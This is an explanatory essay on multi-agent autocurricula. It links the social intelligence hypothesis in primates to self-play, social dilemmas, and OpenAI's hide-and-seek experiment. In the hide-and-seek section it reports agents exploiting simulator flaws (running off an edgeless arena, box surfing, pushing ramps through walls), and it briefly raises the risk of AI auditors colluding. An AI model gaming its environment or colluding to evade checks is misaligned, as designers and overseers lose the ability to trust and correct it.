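# Multi-agent autocurricula: can competition and cooperation between learning agents recreate the social pressures that shaped animal minds?

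## What do "autocurriculum" and "social selection pressure" mean?

A multi-agent autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning programs create for one another by competing and cooperating. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced the term in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They began with a solo board game in which the player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it by trial and error has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way of the black territory, and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

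Some decades earlier, biologists had similarly suggested that the hardest part of a monkey's life may be dealing with other monkeys. Some researchers combine the two ideas, arguing that social life drove the evolution of animal intelligence by a process like the one that turns the solitary game into Go, and that machines trained among other learners could gain ability in the same way.

### Learning to play a simple game

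Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough to show all the parts of a learning system. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts and learns. Here it observes nine squares and marks one of them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, but a table with one number per position is enough for this game. The reward is the number that training pushes the agent to increase. The designer normally sets it, for example at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. These rewards make the game zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses.

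Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them. In the table, each number estimates the final reward that the agent can expect from that position. Finished games have their true values and everything else starts at 0. The agent mostly picks the move that leads to the highest number, and now and then tries another at random. After a move it shifts the earlier position's number a little towards the later one's:

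V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α [V(later) − V(earlier)]

Here α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1, the value of a position that leads straight to a win rises from 0 to 0.1. In the next game that takes the same path, the value of the position before it rises from 0 to 0.01. Over many games, these updates spread backwards until the opening positions also have useful values.

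*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general aim of agent i as finding the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ, the discounted sum of its rewards r over time t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. When several agents learn at once, each one's reward depends on what the others do, so a policy that earns high rewards against one opponent can do badly against the next.

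The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it plays against current or past copies of itself, and in noughts and crosses we can work out roughly what should happen. At first both sides move at random, and the agent learns that three in a row wins. Its copy learns this too, so the agent now loses games when it ignores an opponent's two in a row, and it learns to block. Once both sides block, a single threat no longer wins, so the agent learns to fork, which means making two threats at once. The next lesson is how to prevent forks. Real training would be messier, but each lesson becomes worth learning because the other side has learned the previous one. Biologists call such a series of adaptations and counter-adaptations between rivals an arms race. This one is short, because two players who block every threat and prevent every fork will draw every game.

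### Curriculum and autocurriculum

That progression from blocking to forking is an autocurriculum. Leibo and colleagues use the word for a series of challenges that arises when several "adaptive units" interact and keep adjusting to one another, without any outsider supplying the challenges. An adaptive unit can be an evolving species, a learning agent or a whole society, so the term applies to both animals and programs. They use "challenge" to mean a change in how well one policy does compared with others. For example, blocking makes the single threat worth less and the fork worth more.

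An ordinary curriculum moves agents from easier tasks to harder ones, as *cMALC-D* (2025), a paper on training groups of agents, describes it, and somebody or something has to put the tasks in order. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) covers both curricula that people design and ones that programs generate. In *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022), a second learning agent acts as the teacher and chooses the student's next task. All of these methods rely on transfer, the use on a new task of what an agent learned on another. Practice in small mazes, for example, is useful only if it helps in large ones. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) name two drawbacks in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. The hardest task in the curriculum limits what the agent can learn, and building a suitable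 progression takes a lot of work.

Usage has since loosened. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) applies "autocurricula" to task sequences that an AI model picks after watching video of the agents at play. In one case, a team of agents in the strategy game StarCraft was losing every match, and scores alone gave no sign that it was close to winning. The video showed that the team kept gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then wasting it, so the model kept the team on the same task, and its win rate rose to about 80%.

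This is a sensible technique, but the video model is outside the game and picks exercises to help the players. In the original, narrower sense of the term, nobody picks the exercises. A rival learns to block because blocking raises its own reward, and what the other side learns is a by-product. The distinction can be unclear, since a teacher program may also learn from its student, and then the two are adapting to each other. I would still separate the cases by whether the second learner gains from the student's progress, as a teacher does, or from winning, as a rival does. Only the narrow sense applies to animals, since nobody chooses exercises for them in the wild.

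Such challenges come from social dilemmas as well as rivalry. In a social dilemma, each party does better by being selfish, but all do worse if all are selfish. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Zhang and colleagues use, a prisoner who confesses while the other lies serves one year, and the liar serves eight. If both confess, they serve seven years each, and if both lie, they serve two each. Each prisoner saves a year by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve five more years if they both confess than if they both lie. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one dilemma tends to produce another. For example, a society can hire watchmen to catch cheats, but someone then has to monitor the watchmen.

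Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex abilities without a built-in stopping point. Noughts and crosses is clearly not open-ended. Leibo and colleagues think richer games can keep producing new abilities for much longer, though they grant that an autocurriculum may also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Selection on social behaviour

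Natural selection acts on inherited differences that affect how many offspring an animal leaves. Many of these effects come from weather, food and predators. A social selection pressure is an effect on an animal's reproduction that comes from its interactions with members of its own species. *Social Selection and Indirect Genetic Effects in Structured populations* uses "social" for any interaction that influences another individual's fitness (roughly, its success in surviving and reproducing), including aggression, spite and dominance as well as cooperation.

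Some biologists use a stricter definition. *Selection for territory acquisition is modulated by social network structure*, a study of a wild songbird, describes selection that depends on the combination of an animal's own traits and those of its associates. For instance, an aggressive bird might do well among timid neighbours but badly among aggressive ones. This definition is the closest to an autocurriculum, because the value of a trait changes when an animal's associates change.

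Wild baboons show how large social effects can be. *Social influences on survival and reproduction* (Alberts, 2018) brings together more than four decades of observations from the Amboseli basin in Kenya. Only about half of the females there live to the typical age of first birth, so selection can be strong. Higher-ranking adult females reproduce faster, and adult females that have friendly contact with others more often survive better throughout adulthood. Other baboons are also a danger, and sometimes kill infants.

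These are correlations, and one of the best-known examples has not held up. Earlier work at Amboseli had found that sociable mothers lose fewer infants. In *Re-evaluating the relationship between female social bonds and infant survival*, Creighton, Lerch and colleagues (2024), including Alberts, reanalysed the data. Female baboons are drawn to young infants and groom their mothers, so a mother may look sociable because her infant is alive. The choice of time window could even reverse the result. Mothers with more female contact appeared to lose fewer infants when contact was measured in the six months after birth, but more when it was measured in the six months before an infant's death or first birthday. Once the researchers allowed for such changes in the mothers' behaviour, the benefit disappeared. This correction does not affect the separate finding that links a female's friendly contacts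 to her own survival.

### Humphrey's hypothesis and its successors

The social intelligence hypothesis is the claim that the demands of social life were a main reason intelligence evolved. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave the classic statement in *The social function of intellect* (1976). In a postscript, he credits Alison Jolly's 1966 paper on lemurs with anticipating several of his points.

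Humphrey began by asking why apes are so clever when they seem to need so little inference to make a living. In the laboratory, they can reason their way through problems they have never met, an ability he called creative intellect, but he could not see what they used it for in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, and they seemed to lead the simplest life of all the animals in the forest. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying one another.

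Humphrey's answer was the difficulty of living with others. He suggested that Robinson Crusoe's real difficulties began when Man Friday arrived, and proposed that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together". Apes and humans depend on practical knowledge, which the young can acquire only in a community that protects and teaches them. But such a community mixes ages and families whose interests clash over food and mates. Each member gains from keeping the group intact, and also from outmanoeuvring others within it. To do both, an animal has to look ahead through moves and replies, as in chess, using evidence that keeps changing, partly because of its own actions. Humphrey thought the chess comparison left out something important, because a chess player plays only to win, whereas social animals temper their selfishness with sympathy, a tendency to make another's goals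 partly their own.

Humphrey then described what he called an evolutionary ratchet. An animal's competitors belong to its own breeding population, so any heritable gain in the ability to outwit them spreads and raises the level of skill they all face. Humphrey expected this to continue until social arguments took up more time than the animals could spare. This ratchet is an autocurriculum that runs over generations, and Leibo and colleagues cite him for it. However, they mention only manipulating others to climb a dominance hierarchy, and leave out cohesion and sympathy, which are a large part of what he wrote. If he was right, a purely competitive game can reproduce only some of the pressures he described.

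Humphrey also wanted a laboratory test of social skill, and wondered whether the animal's partner could be a "social robot" controlled by a computer. The animal would have to adapt to reach its goal, because conditions would keep changing, partly in response to its own behaviour. In multi-agent training, learning agents take the place of both the animal and its partner.

Later writers developed several versions of the idea. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) distinguish five in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, and two of them matter most here. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed, emphasizes competition for food and mates, with deception as its hallmark. The social brain hypothesis, which Dunbar and Shultz defend, holds that primates band together mainly against predators and need large brains to keep a close-knit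 group coordinated. Dunbar and Shultz object that the Machiavellian version never explains why animals stay in a group whose members exploit them. A simulation of the Machiavellian version needs rivals, and a simulation of the social brain version also needs something that makes it dangerous to leave the group.

Between them, these accounts and the field studies around them point to six pressures:

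- Rivals learn. In Humphrey's picture the other player is "reactive and intelligent", so a tactic that works today may fail tomorrow.
- Allies can outweigh individual strength. *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales* recounts a case in which middle-ranking male rhesus macaques formed coalitions and ousted the top male. In Assamese macaques, strong bonds between males went with coalitions, which in turn predicted later rank.
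- Deception pays, at least sometimes, and detecting it should pay too. Dunbar and Shultz report that primate species with a relatively larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, deceive one another more often.
- Reciprocity makes help a kind of currency. Baboons exchange grooming, and an animal that gives it has an interest in getting something back.
- Rank affects access to food and mates. Males are not the only ones to compete for it: *Social competition and selection in males and females* stresses that females often fight hard over status and breeding opportunities.
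- Recognising individuals underlies most of the rest. The evidence here is indirect. *Paternal Relatedness Predicts the Strength of Social Bonds among Female Rhesus Macaques* describes relationships in which past dealings shape later ones, with a few strong bonds among many weak ones. It is hard to see how an animal could manage that without telling its companions apart.

Comparing animals with trained agents also requires distinguishing motives from rewards. A motive is a lasting disposition to seek or avoid something across situations, while a reward is a number used in training. The noughts-and-crosses agent learned from rewards for winning and would keep making the same moves after training ended and the rewards stopped, but this doesn't show that it wants to win. The technical term "intrinsic motivation" can mislead because it refers to a kind of reward, which is also just a number used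 in training. This reward is given for something internal to the learner, such as meeting novel situations, rather than for success at an outside task.

We can then ask whether the experiments put agents under all the pressures in the list or only a few, and whether they produced minds with abilities or motives like those of social animals. The two answers may differ, because similar pressures might produce quite different minds, and an agent might learn an animal-like skill for reasons unrelated to social life.

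## Why would learning among other learners keep producing new abilities?

Leibo and colleagues called their 2019 paper a manifesto, and it reports no new experiments. They argue that a learner stops improving once it has nothing left to learn from its environment, as in the solitary version of Go, and that researchers cannot build new environments fast enough to prevent this. They add that other learners create new challenges as they improve, but that new abilities will keep appearing only if the challenges do not repeat.

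### The "problem problem"

The manifesto defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. By that definition, an agent can become only as clever as its environments require. At the time, researchers trained agents in virtual mazes, on rough terrain and on tests borrowed from psychology laboratories, and people had to design each one much as they would a video game. Leibo and colleagues called this bottleneck the "problem problem".

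Supplying tasks remains a problem for language models, the systems behind chatbots, as it was for agents trained in mazes. For the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies about the environments in which these models now practise programming and office work. Several put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and one said a good replica of a complex product, such as the messaging program Slack, costs about $300,000. Barber and Denain call making tasks and environments "a key bottleneck".

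Language models can also ease the shortage of training environments, without rival learners. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model start from the names of 100 popular websites and write 1,000 working applications with 10,000 tasks, at a cost of about $57 per hundred applications. Agents trained only in these applications carried their skills over to three outside tests. If the only problem were too few environments, generating them this way might solve it.

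What a rival adds is difficulty that rises with the learner's skill. Barber and Denain's interviewees stressed that a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, so somebody has to keep adjusting the mix. In self-play the opponent is a copy, and the match is close without any adjustment. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the advantage with the formula behind chess ratings. If f is a player's strength, v beats w with probability

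P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[f(v) − f(w)]))

where α is a positive constant. It follows that a small gain in strength raises P at a rate of αP(1 − P). Between equals, P is 0.5 and the rate is 0.25α. For a player who already wins 99% of games, the rate is about 0.01α, so the results give very little sign of which changes are improvements.

### Choosing a strategy and learning to carry it out

In their manifesto, Leibo and colleagues separate choosing a strategy from the skill of carrying it out. In noughts and crosses the two are the same, because an agent that decides to block only has to mark a square. But a footballer can decide in a moment to shoot a penalty into the top right corner and may need months to learn how. The researchers call this skill an implementation policy, a way of combining elementary actions to carry out the chosen strategy.

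If the goalkeeper always stays in the middle, a shot into either corner scores, so a kicker who has learned to hit the left corner has no reason to practise the right. Once the keeper learns to dive left, the right corner becomes the kicker's best choice. A small change in the keeper's habits has given the kicker a new skill that takes long practice to learn. When the kicker masters it, the keeper has to adapt in turn.

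The kicker was not trying to experiment. Designers of reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent must give up reward to experiment, because it tries something new instead of taking its best known action. The noughts-and-crosses agent does this whenever it makes a random move. Random moves also rarely produce complicated behaviour. If a trick takes ten particular actions in a row and every step offers five options, random play will find it about once in ten million attempts. If two agents must each do this at the same time, the chance falls to about one in 95 trillion.

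Leibo and colleagues call their alternative "exploration by exploitation". The agent always does what currently seems to earn the most reward, and what that is keeps changing as its rival adapts. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the argument, contrasts this with intrinsic motivation. A reward for novelty makes an agent explore, but the designer still has to choose the direction. With a rival, the direction comes from the agent's own weaknesses, because the rival gains by exploiting them.

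However, the keeper's dive makes the old shot worse without making the new one easier to find. If the new shot still takes ten exact actions in a row, the kicker may keep losing. Exploration by exploitation can work only if the agent can reach each new skill from the skills it already has. Self-play helps with this at the start. As Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out, a beginner who trains against a grandmaster never wins and so never gets a reward to learn from, whereas a beginner who plays another beginner sometimes wins. But self-play doesn't guarantee that later skills will be as easy to reach.

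### Challenges from outside and inside a group

A rival that changes its strategy poses what the manifesto calls an exogenous challenge, one that comes from another adaptive unit at the same level. An endogenous challenge comes from competition or poor coordination among a unit's own parts. A body, for example, depends on its cells giving up most of their competition with one another, and cancer cells resume it. Ant and bee colonies face a similar problem when workers lay their own eggs. An agent with no parts can face only exogenous challenges, but a group of agents can face both. Pressure from outside may ease conflict inside the group, because a colony whose workers cooperate is more likely to win against other colonies.

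Endogenous challenges matter to the argument because Leibo and colleagues think they can multiply. In a fishery shared by ten households, an extra boatload might earn the household that takes it 10 but thin the stock, costing every household 3 in later catches. Each household gains 7 by taking the extra load, whatever the others do, but if all ten take it, each ends up 20 worse off. No household can solve this by holding back alone. If the village then agrees on a fine of 8 for taking the extra load, the gain of 7 becomes a loss of 1. Leibo and colleagues call such a system of rules, norms or beliefs an institution, and treat it as an innovation by the group.

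The fine works only if somebody watches the boats. Watching takes time and benefits everyone, so each household would rather leave it to the others, which creates a new social dilemma. The village can hire a watchman, but a household that would gain 7 from an extra load can pay him 4 to ignore it, and both profit. An inspector could check on the watchman, but then somebody could bribe the inspector. Leibo and colleagues call this pattern, in which solving one social dilemma creates another, the "no-free lunch" property. The village has had to learn restraint, then how to share the cost of enforcement, then how to detect corruption, though nobody outside the village set these problems.

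Several models in the literature seem to offer an escape, and the manifesto answers them in turn:

- Where offences are easy to spot, as in the use of farmland, enforcement may be so cheap that no serious new dilemma arises. Leibo and colleagues accept this, but note that monitoring is expensive for many shared resources.
- If many people punish an offender together, nobody bears much of the cost. Somebody must still organise them, and the models leave out what that costs.
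- A cheat in one area of life may lose their good name in all the others. This gives cheats a reason to fake a good reputation, and the community then has to police reputations.

These are reasonable replies to particular models, but they do not establish a general law, and the paper lists a formal statement of the property among its open questions. Even if the law holds, learners may not keep gaining new abilities. For example, an inspector who checks on the watchman is much the same invention as the watchman, so a village could keep adding levels of supervision and learn little after the first two.

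The same regress arises today in the supervision of AI. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) ask who will audit the AI systems that audit others. They propose a constitutional answer, in which systems belonging to different branches of government and to companies would check one another. For instance, a labour department's system might examine a company's hiring algorithm for bias. This would replace an endless hierarchy of auditors with mutual checks, but the systems could collude, and preventing that would be another problem.

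### Rock-paper-scissors

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge in their manifesto that learning among other learners can stop producing new abilities, because an autocurriculum can become one that "endlessly chases its own tail". This can happen in rock-paper-scissors if each round of training produces the best answer to the rival's last move. An agent that starts with rock learns paper, the rival answers with scissors, and the agent then needs rock again. The same three challenges repeat for as long as training lasts.

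Balduzzi and colleagues trace the failure to simple self-play's assumption that a win over the latest opponent is also progress against all the earlier ones. This is correct in a transitive game, where each player has a strength rating and the outcome depends only on the difference between the two ratings. In a cyclic game, a player's losses to some opponents exactly cancel its wins against others, so no player is stronger overall. They proved that every symmetric, two-player, zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Rock-paper-scissors has only the cyclic part. A game with a large transitive part gives self-play more room to make real progress, at least until a player plays it perfectly.

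Memory is an obvious remedy for going in circles. In a method called fictitious play, an agent answers the whole record of its rival's moves instead of the latest one, and *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes a form of self-play that can avoid cycles in this way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when both sides learn like this and settle ties in a fixed order. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, each run two moves longer than the last. The players therefore still go round, ever more slowly, but the overall proportions even out:

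| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 |

The agent's average strategy thus approaches playing each move a third of the time. An agent that picks its moves at random in those proportions wins, draws and loses equally often against any opponent. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) includes a proof that this is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No rival can exploit the agent, so none gives it a reason to change. Memory has ended the repetition, but the agent still has only the three moves it started with.

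Rock-paper-scissors is a harsh test, because a player has nothing to learn except which move to choose. In the penalty contest, the players would learn real shots and dives during the first cycle. Later cycles might improve those skills, since a shot that beat a clumsy keeper may fail against a practised one, but the players would still be improving skills they already had. Leibo and colleagues allow for this, writing that the details of execution may differ on each repetition while the underlying challenges stay the same.

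They are more hopeful about games with a vast number of strategies, such as Go and chess, in which self-play did seem to them to keep finding new ideas. Rosseau and colleagues argue more carefully that, in theory, innovation in an autocurriculum can grow without bound unless it is limited by the strategies the environment permits or the agents' capacity to learn. These limits affect many games, including noughts and crosses and any richer game in which the agents stop being able to learn before they run out of strategies.

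### Cultural memory and self-domestication

Leibo and colleagues also ask why other apes have not accumulated inventions as humans have, since rivalry and conflict within groups are common throughout the animal kingdom. They answer that each new challenge must build on the solutions to earlier ones, and that humans may have managed this because their cultural memory is exceptionally long. They sketch two feedback loops that could have driven the process.

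Cumulative culture contains a feedback loop. As a population grows, people compete for limited resources, and the competition rewards new techniques. People copy one another accurately, so a useful technique spreads, feeds more people and makes the population grow again. A large population is also less likely than a small one to lose a technique by accident, such as when the only person who has mastered it dies. The loop continues until the environment can support no more people and no new invention can raise that limit.

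The other loop is self-domestication. People in a larger group have more chances to break its norms, for instance through violent outbursts, to which young men are especially prone. Small-scale societies have often punished aggression by execution, so over generations aggressive people would leave fewer descendants. A calmer population tolerates strangers better, which may have allowed communication, and eventually language, to develop. People who can talk can gossip about offenders and plan punishments together, which strengthens selection against aggression. The group also accumulates institutions during this process.

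Both loops are hypotheses about prehistory, drawn from existing work in anthropology and biology. The manifesto does not test them, and it leaves open how to set up such loops in a computer. Memory cannot be the whole answer either, because in rock-paper-scissors the fictitious player forgets nothing and still learns nothing new. The world also has to contain inventions that combine, as a blade and a stick do to make a spear, and rock-paper-scissors has none.

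The contrast with other animals has also become less sharp. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports the finding in its title and also describes how a macaque tradition changed. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque named Imo began washing sand off sweet potatoes in a freshwater stream. Within a decade, macaques were also dipping the potatoes in seawater between bites. By the 1980s some were stealing potatoes that others had washed, and some were digging pools in secluded spots where thieves would not see them. This theft and concealment look like a minor arms race within a tradition. However, *The transition from animal to human culture* argues that animal traditions spread and persist but generally do not improve or grow more complex, while human culture seems able to do so indefinitely. Leibo and colleagues can keep most of their contrast if they treat it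 as a large difference of degree.

### The 2023 version

In the later paper, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, recast the argument in terms of data. A system that learns from a fixed collection of data can learn only what the collection supports. For example, they say, an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it soon repeats the same actions and produces nothing new. Other agents keep the data changing. The researchers hope for "compounding innovation", in which each invention creates the conditions for the next, and they look for it in three forms of social organisation.

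The simplest source of new abilities is collective living, in which animals affect one another just by being near each other. Crowding pushes some of them to find food that others have overlooked, and arms races between rivals refine particular skills, as they did among simulated agents in games such as hide-and-seek. But crowding seldom leads to solutions that require cooperation. Arms races are also limited, at least in two-player zero-sum games. As the players improve, the strategies still worth using shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

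In social relationships, animals also recognise one another as individuals. An animal that knows its partners can return favours, and this rewards cheating, then detecting cheats, then avoiding detection. It can also copy successful companions. But if inventing a behaviour takes much more effort than copying it, copiers may do better than inventors, so fewer animals invent and soon there is little worth copying.

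Major transitions are the rare events in which separate units merge into a larger one, as single cells did when they formed bodies. The larger unit can then arrange the incentives of its parts so that they cooperate and specialise. This could solve problems that no member could solve alone, such as overfishing in the village. But clever parts are hard to control, and evolution tends to simplify them. In ants and other highly social insects, for example, specialised castes have smaller brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues regard human culture as an exception. Language lets groups coordinate people closely, yet individuals still move between overlapping groups and keep their general abilities.

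The paper acknowledges that current multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation" and that each mechanism has had only partial success by itself. It predicts that a system combining them all will do better. That may be right, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it, and the prediction is hard to test. If a combined system stalled, its builders could always say that something was missing or that they had combined the mechanisms badly. The one clear success the paper can cite is human history, which happened once and with all the mechanisms present together.

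*TerraLingua* (2026) isolated the factor the manifesto relied on most. Language models controlled agents that searched for food on a grid, could produce offspring and died after at most 100 time steps. The agents could also leave written notes that remained after they died. The models' networks never changed, so anything that accumulated over the generations had to be in the notes. Another language model rated how new each note was and traced which earlier notes had influenced it. In the standard version, the longest chain of influence between notes in a run averaged 175 links. When agents could write notes but nobody could see them afterwards, the chains stayed short.

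This is fair evidence that a lasting record lets later agents build on earlier ones, though the experiment had only five runs of each version and used a language model as judge. It is much weaker evidence that innovations compound. Most notes scored zero for novelty, and only about 0.4% in the standard version reached the medium or high range. The agents had also absorbed a great deal of human culture beforehand, so they may have been recalling more than inventing when they wrote energy-sharing protocols and manifestos for independence. It is also unclear whether the notes helped them survive, since populations lasted 1,671 time steps on average when agents could read one another's notes and 2,251 when they could not.

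## What happened in the hide-and-seek experiment?

Six months after Leibo and colleagues published their manifesto, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI reported an experiment that produced a long autocurriculum (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). They trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps. Reward depended almost entirely on whether the seekers could see the hiders. Over more than 450 million games, the hiders learned to build forts, the seekers learned to break in, and each side then learned to counter the other's methods.

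### The game

The arena is a square with walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. A physics simulator computes how everything moves and collides. Each team has one to three agents. A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects.

In each of the other 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite, so the game is zero-sum. If all the hiders stay out of sight throughout, each earns 144. If a seeker finds one of them after 44 steps and keeps it in view, each hider ends with 44 − 100 = −56. Touching a box or climbing a ramp earns nothing in itself, so objects are useful only if they affect who can see whom.

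Agents also lose reward for straying far outside the arena. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their designers, reports that the ground had no edge in an early version. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they won every time. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty. The autocurriculum therefore depended partly on the designers removing a strategy that the seekers could not counter.

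At each step an agent can push itself along, turn, grab and lock. Grabbing attaches the agent to a nearby object in front of it. Locking fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

The designers built in these last two actions, which is a fair objection to some descriptions of the experiment. An animal has to learn to grip a stone and cannot fix it to the ground at will. In the manifesto's terms, the designers supplied part of the implementation policy, as if the footballer could already kick accurately. The agents still had to learn to steer a box to a doorway, turn it to fill the gap and finish before the seekers were free to move. So the experiment is better evidence of how agents choose and combine actions than of how they acquire manual skill.

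### How the agents learned

The hiders and seekers all used the same policy, but each agent had its own observations and memory. An agent received information such as the positions and speeds of objects and other agents, rather than a picture of the arena, and only for those in front of it and in its line of sight. The standard neural network was small, with 1.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

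The researchers trained the policy network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard form of reinforcement learning. This method adds a second network, the critic, which estimates how much more reward an agent will earn. If the critic predicts 20 for a hider and the hider earns 60, its actions turned out better than expected, so training makes them more likely. If the hider earns −10, training makes them less likely. The method also limits how much the policy changes in one update, because a large change after a few lucky games could ruin skills the agent already has.

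During training, the critic received information about the whole arena, including things a hider inside a room could not see, such as whether a seeker outside had picked up a ramp. This let it estimate the hider's prospects more accurately. The agents chose their actions without the critic, so they never had this extra information when they played. But when Baker and colleagues limited the critic's input to what the agent itself could see, progress stalled at ramp use.

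The agents learned by self-play. Hiders and seekers shared one policy, so practice as a seeker also changed the network that the hiders used. Agents with separate policies also went through all six phases, but they needed more games.

### The six phases

Baker and colleagues give the timing of the first five phases. The figure for the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), which puts box surfing at almost 390 million games, slightly later than Baker and colleagues do.

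| Phase | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Forts | Hiders shut themselves in with boxes | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb over the walls | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders put the ramps out of reach | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride on boxes | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes first | About 458 million |

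The researchers could not identify these phases from the scores alone, because in a zero-sum game both sides can improve while the average reward stays level. They tracked other measures, such as how far the boxes and ramps moved and whether the agents locked them. The total of six phases therefore depends partly on their judgement of what counted as a new strategy.

Seekers earned more reward when they kept hiders in view, so they first learned to chase, and the hiders learned to run. Running is a poor defence when a seeker can see across open ground, so the hiders then learned to push boxes into doorways, or together against walls, and lock them there. The boxes blocked both the seekers' view and their way in, and the hiders had 96 steps to arrange them.

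While the hiders were still running about in the open, a seeker could chase them, so it gained nothing by moving a ramp. Chasing stopped working once the hiders shut themselves inside a fort. The boxes were too high to climb unaided, but a seeker could push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in.

The hiders responded by learning to move the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and lock them there. This would have wasted time before the seekers used ramps, but now it could decide the game. The hiders learned it in about 10 million more games, compared with 75 million for the seekers to learn to use ramps. They may have learned faster because they could already move and lock boxes, and mainly had to apply the same skill to another object.

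Baker and colleagues expected the process to end there. About 270 million games later, the seekers found a way to use a ramp that they could not move. They brought a box to the locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, grabbed it and rode it across the arena to the hiders' fort. The researchers called this box surfing. Seekers had not needed it before the hiders began locking the ramps away, because they had an easier way in. The hiders responded by learning to lock every box in place before building their shelter, which had previously been unnecessary.

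Surfing depends on a flaw in the simulation. As Dharna and colleagues explain, an agent can apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground. If it does this while holding the box under its feet, the box moves too. A real animal standing on a crate cannot drag the crate along this way. The hiders found another flaw that let them force a ramp through the wall and out of the arena by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

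The agents could not tell which effects their designers had intended. Surfing is good evidence that competition can lead agents to possibilities that people had overlooked, but much weaker evidence that the agents learned skills useful in the physical world. With more realistic physics, the seekers could not have surfed and the hiders would have had no reason to defend against it, so this sequence of strategies would probably have stopped at ramp defence.

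The long wait before surfing also fits the weakness in exploration by exploitation, since locking the ramps did not make surfing easier to discover. A seeker had to bring a box to the right place, climb onto it, hold it and push, and most of these steps earned no reward on their own. But the seeker already knew how to climb ramps and move boxes, so surfing combined old skills.

### Were the agents using tools?

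The paper's title calls this "tool use", which may remind readers of a chimpanzee cracking nuts with a stone. The term needs a careful definition. *Robot tool use*, a survey of the subject, points out that if the term covered any use of an object to achieve a goal, a robot would be using the floor as a tool by standing on it.

*Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* quotes the most influential definition of animal tool use. It requires a loose or movable object that changes the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or the user. The user must also be one that "holds and directly manipulates the tool during or prior to use", and must be responsible for orienting it properly. A seeker that drags a ramp to a wall, lines it up and climbs it meets this definition because the ramp changes the seeker's own position. Even surfing seems to qualify, although it would be physically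 impossible in the real world. Forts are a less clear case because they work by staying in place. Locking a ramp in a corner is also less clear, since it only stops other agents from using the ramp.

This definition covers only behaviour, not thought. *Response: Commentary: Dog Stick Chewing*, part of a dispute over whether dogs that chew sticks are using tools, defends that choice by arguing that very different mental processes can lead to tool use. Others think the categories should reflect those differences. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* separates flexible tool users, which can make or use an object to solve a problem, from stereotyped ones, whose actions with objects are not aimed at solving one. *Impacted Bones* (2026), a paper on early human relatives, warns that the choice of definition can affect how researchers interpret a primate's mental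 abilities.

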